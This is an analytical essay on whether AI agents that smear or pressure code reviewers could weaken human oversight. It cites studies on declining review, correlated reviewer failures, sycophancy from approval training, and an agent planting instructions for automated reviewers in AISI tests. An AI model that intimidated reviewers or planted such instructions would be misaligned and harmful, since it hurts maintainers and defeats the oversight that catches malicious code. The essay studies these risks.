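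The share of requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Most of the decline in human review was in reviews with written comments, which fell from about 39% of requests to 21%. Human approvals without comment stayed at about half of requests.

These reviewers were checking their colleagues' work, and nothing in the study suggests that they feared an attack. Yet the company's human review coverage fell by almost a quarter, from 89% to 68%, as the volume of work grew. Fear of attack would have to prevent about one in four human reviews to reduce oversight as much.

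The loss of review did little visible harm. The share of requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers weren't noticeably more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. If a company can lose this much review without obvious trouble, the deterrence argument may overstate the harm from each lost review. But ordinary bugs are a poor test of whether people can catch a malicious agent. Someone who hides harmful code, as Jia Tan did in XZ Utils, tries not to break anything, so nobody has a reason to reverse the change.

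Individual reviewers also seem to relax with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed agents' work at least ten times, and compared the earlier and later parts of each person's record. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers left 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest tenth of reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise over the period, so reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient overall.

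*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same pattern from the same collection of pull requests, so it adds little independent support. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habituation, but reviewers may have written fewer comments because the agents improved and made fewer mistakes. Developers updated the agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality.

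Fear of agents like MJ Rathbun can't explain this leniency, because the reviews date from 2025, before the attack on Shambaugh. If maintainers approved more of agents' work after February 2026, a researcher would need to show that the increase exceeded the existing trend before attributing it to fear.

More encouragingly, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the share for human-written requests. This is consistent with the growing leniency if people now review more of the agents' work, but less closely.

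Reviewing the code that people use to build AI is closer to overseeing AI itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted code than they had on code in early 2024, and 54% fewer on code with no detected AI use. The share of requests without detected AI use that received a formal human review stayed at about 80%, so counting reviews would have missed the drop in comments.

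Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving code without understanding it is meaningless as oversight. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Smears can't deter people from reviewing code if they have already stopped reading it. An outside agent would also have trouble identifying which employee of an AI company rejected a change. The deterrence argument is therefore stronger for public software projects than for the internal work of AI companies, where a failure of oversight might be more dangerous.

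They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, without AI assistance, and halt work that those people can't explain. They expect people to check their work more carefully if they know they may have to answer for it, and cite experimental evidence for this. As with signed peer review, though, a named person may be more careful but is also easier to attack.

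### Why two frightened reviewers can be worse than one

Many institutions guard against mistakes by having two people check the same thing. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of bad changes. One reviewer alone would let 20% through, while two would let through 4% (20% of 20%) if their mistakes are independent. If both became lenient and caught only 60%, they would let through 16% (40% of 40%).

On these figures, two lenient reviewers still do slightly better than one strict reviewer. But this assumes that the two make mistakes independently, and a shared fear makes their mistakes related. Suppose both have read about the same attack and now approve anything from agents that might retaliate, and that a quarter of bad changes come from such agents. Each reviewer still catches 80% of the other three-quarters, or 60% of all bad changes, the same as a lenient reviewer. But both miss every bad change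 from the agents they fear, along with 4% of the rest, so 28% of bad changes get through.

| Reviewers | Bad changes that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Two, each catching 80% independently | 40 |
| Two, each catching 60% independently | 160 |
| One, catching 80% | 200 |
| Two, each catching 60% because they fear the same agents | 280 |

The general formula for two equally good reviewers is

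P = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here P is the share of bad changes that both reviewers miss, m is the share that each misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When the reviewers fear the same agents, m is 0.4 and ρ is 0.5, so P is 0.28. An institution that tested its reviewers one at a time would learn m but not ρ, and would expect 16% of bad changes to get through.

Someone planning to plant malicious code could always use an agent that reviewers fear, and all of its changes would then pass. A third reviewer who had read the same news about smears wouldn't help. A reviewer whose name the agent can't find out might help, which is a good reason to keep the second reviewer anonymous even if the first has to sign.

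The 4% figure is too optimistic even when nobody is afraid. Some bugs are hard for everyone to spot, and a reviewer who sees that a colleague has already approved a change may look less carefully.

### Whether successful pressure would lead to more of it

If pressuring reviewers worked, operators might start to prefer agents that did it. Suppose 5% of agents pressure reviewers who refuse them and get 50% of their requests accepted, while the others get 40%. If operators copy agents in proportion to their success, the odds that an agent applies pressure grow by a quarter in each round of copying (50/40 = 1.25). After ten rounds, about 33% of agents would apply pressure. If reviewers responded to pressure by becoming stricter and accepted only 30% of these agents' requests, the share would fall to about 0.3% over the same ten rounds.

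Operators have little reason to copy the known attempts by agents to pressure maintainers. Matplotlib never merged Rathbun's code, and the maintainer in AISI's tests also refused. The campaign against XZ Utils shows that pressuring a maintainer may work for patient people, but there seems to be no evidence that operators have chosen agents for their ability to intimidate reviewers.

Training could have the same effect without anyone choosing it. If a company trained a coding agent on whether reviewers accepted its work, a frightened reviewer's approval would count as much as a satisfied reviewer's. Over many rounds, the model could become more likely to produce whatever had preceded an approval, including threats.

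Something similar has happened with flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please, even validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main signal.

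El and Zou (2025) deliberately produced a comparable effect in *Moloch's Bargain* by training language models to win over simulated audiences. In a simulated election, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

These cases show that training a model for approval can teach it to deceive or flatter, but not that it would learn to intimidate, since ChatGPT's users gave a thumbs-up when they were pleased. An AI company also has good reason to train intimidation out of its models, because it would get the blame if they smeared people. An operator who trains an open model at home has much less to lose.

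### Whether machines could do the reviewing

An automated reviewer has no reputation to lose, so a smear can't deter it. An AI reviewer could also limit the damage when a human reviewer gives in. Suppose it could block changes by itself and caught 57% of the bad ones, the rate at which GitHub's cheapest AI reviewer found issues in the company's tests. If a frightened human reviewer approved everything, 43% of bad changes would get through instead of all of them.

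But automated reviewers are unreliable in ways that are hard to predict. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short functions and asked AI models to find them. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. For example, the leap-year rule is widely documented, but a reviewer has to know insurance conventions to see that a premium is wrong. Each experiment used only five functions, so the results show that detection varies but don't give a reliable average rate.

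A model can also notice a defect and still approve the change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one of Anthropic's Claude models accepted 28 faulty changes at a high effort setting, and it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have judged that the task didn't require the affected behaviour. A project that relied only on the model's verdicts would have merged all 28 changes.

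Using several AI reviewers adds less protection than using several people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Agreement on real faults isn't bad in itself, but reviewers who notice the same things probably also miss the same things, which is the problem a shared fear creates among people. Pairing a human with an AI therefore looks better than pairing two AIs.

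People who have received AI reviews seem to see them as a supplement to human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a trial at AAAI-26, an AI research conference, in which 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful but 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Programmers also seem to trust AI reviewers less than human ones. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by humans.

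An agent can also try to deceive an automated reviewer. During AISI's tests, an agent tried to plant malicious instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. A successful trick could work on every project that uses the same model for review, whereas someone who intimidates maintainers has to do so one at a time. If projects replaced intimidated maintainers with automated reviewers, failures might therefore be less frequent but affect more projects at once.

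### What it would take to disturb social order

Weaker code review, journalism and election offices would lead to social disorder only if many institutions failed at about the same time. Suppose a court, a newspaper and an election office each have a 5% chance of being unable to function on a given day. All three would fail together on about one day in 8,000 if their failures were unrelated, but this could rise to one day in 20 if the failures had a common cause.

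Smears by different agents over different refusals are mostly unrelated, but many agents run on the same few models. If a training mistake made a popular model more likely to retaliate, agents in many countries might start attacking people in the same week. The developer could quickly withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, but it couldn't recall copies on people's own computers.

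Institutions would also be more likely to fail at the same time if they relied on the same few people. Software comes closest to this, since thousands of organisations may depend on one volunteer's program. But a shared failure doesn't cause disorder if people can fix it quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks worldwide. Most of the computers were working again within about a week.

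Finally, damage would have to outpace repair. If a working institution has a chance f of breaking down in a year and takes T years to recover, the share out of action settles at

fT / (1 + fT)

If attacks disable 5% of working institutions a year (f = 5%) and recovery takes six months, about 2% of institutions are out of action at any moment. With the same f but a recovery time of ten years, the share is 33%.

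Human intimidation campaigns suggest that these conditions matter. In 1976 a court in Turin began trying the founders of the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group. In April 1977 the group murdered Fulvio Croce, the head of the city's bar association, who had taken on the defendants' case after they rejected their lawyers. The court then called citizens for jury service, but so many produced medical certificates that it couldn't form a jury and postponed the trial. Nobody had attacked these citizens, so they were the kind of onlookers the deterrence argument is about.

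The following year the court found enough willing jurors, including Adelaide Aglietta, the leader of a small political party. The trial continued while the Red Brigades kidnapped and murdered the former prime minister Aldo Moro, and in June 1978 the court convicted most of the defendants. The intimidation had delayed one trial by about a year. Other institutions kept working, and the court could draw replacement jurors from a whole city.

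Intimidation was far more successful in Mississippi in 1875. White supremacists allied with the Democratic Party used murder and threats to stop Black citizens and other Republicans from voting or running for office. A US Senate committee reported the next year that Republicans in several counties had withdrawn their candidates under threat and accepted candidates the Democrats had chosen. Yazoo County had a large Black majority, but the Republicans received only seven votes there. The federal government had declined the governor's request for troops.

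The Democrats won the legislature and forced the governor out of office in 1876. They then controlled most of the institutions that could have punished the violence. Most Black Mississippians couldn't vote freely again until after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The campaign had struck many counties within months and targeted the few local leaders the Republicans depended on, and the winners had strong reasons to prevent a recovery.

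Both campaigns used murder, which frightens people much more than a blog post does. AI agents could threaten far more people at once, but an agent that retaliates over its own rejected code doesn't gain control of a court or an election office. For smears to do what the violence did in Mississippi, an organised movement would probably have to aim them at many institutions at the same time, then fill the posts that frightened people left.
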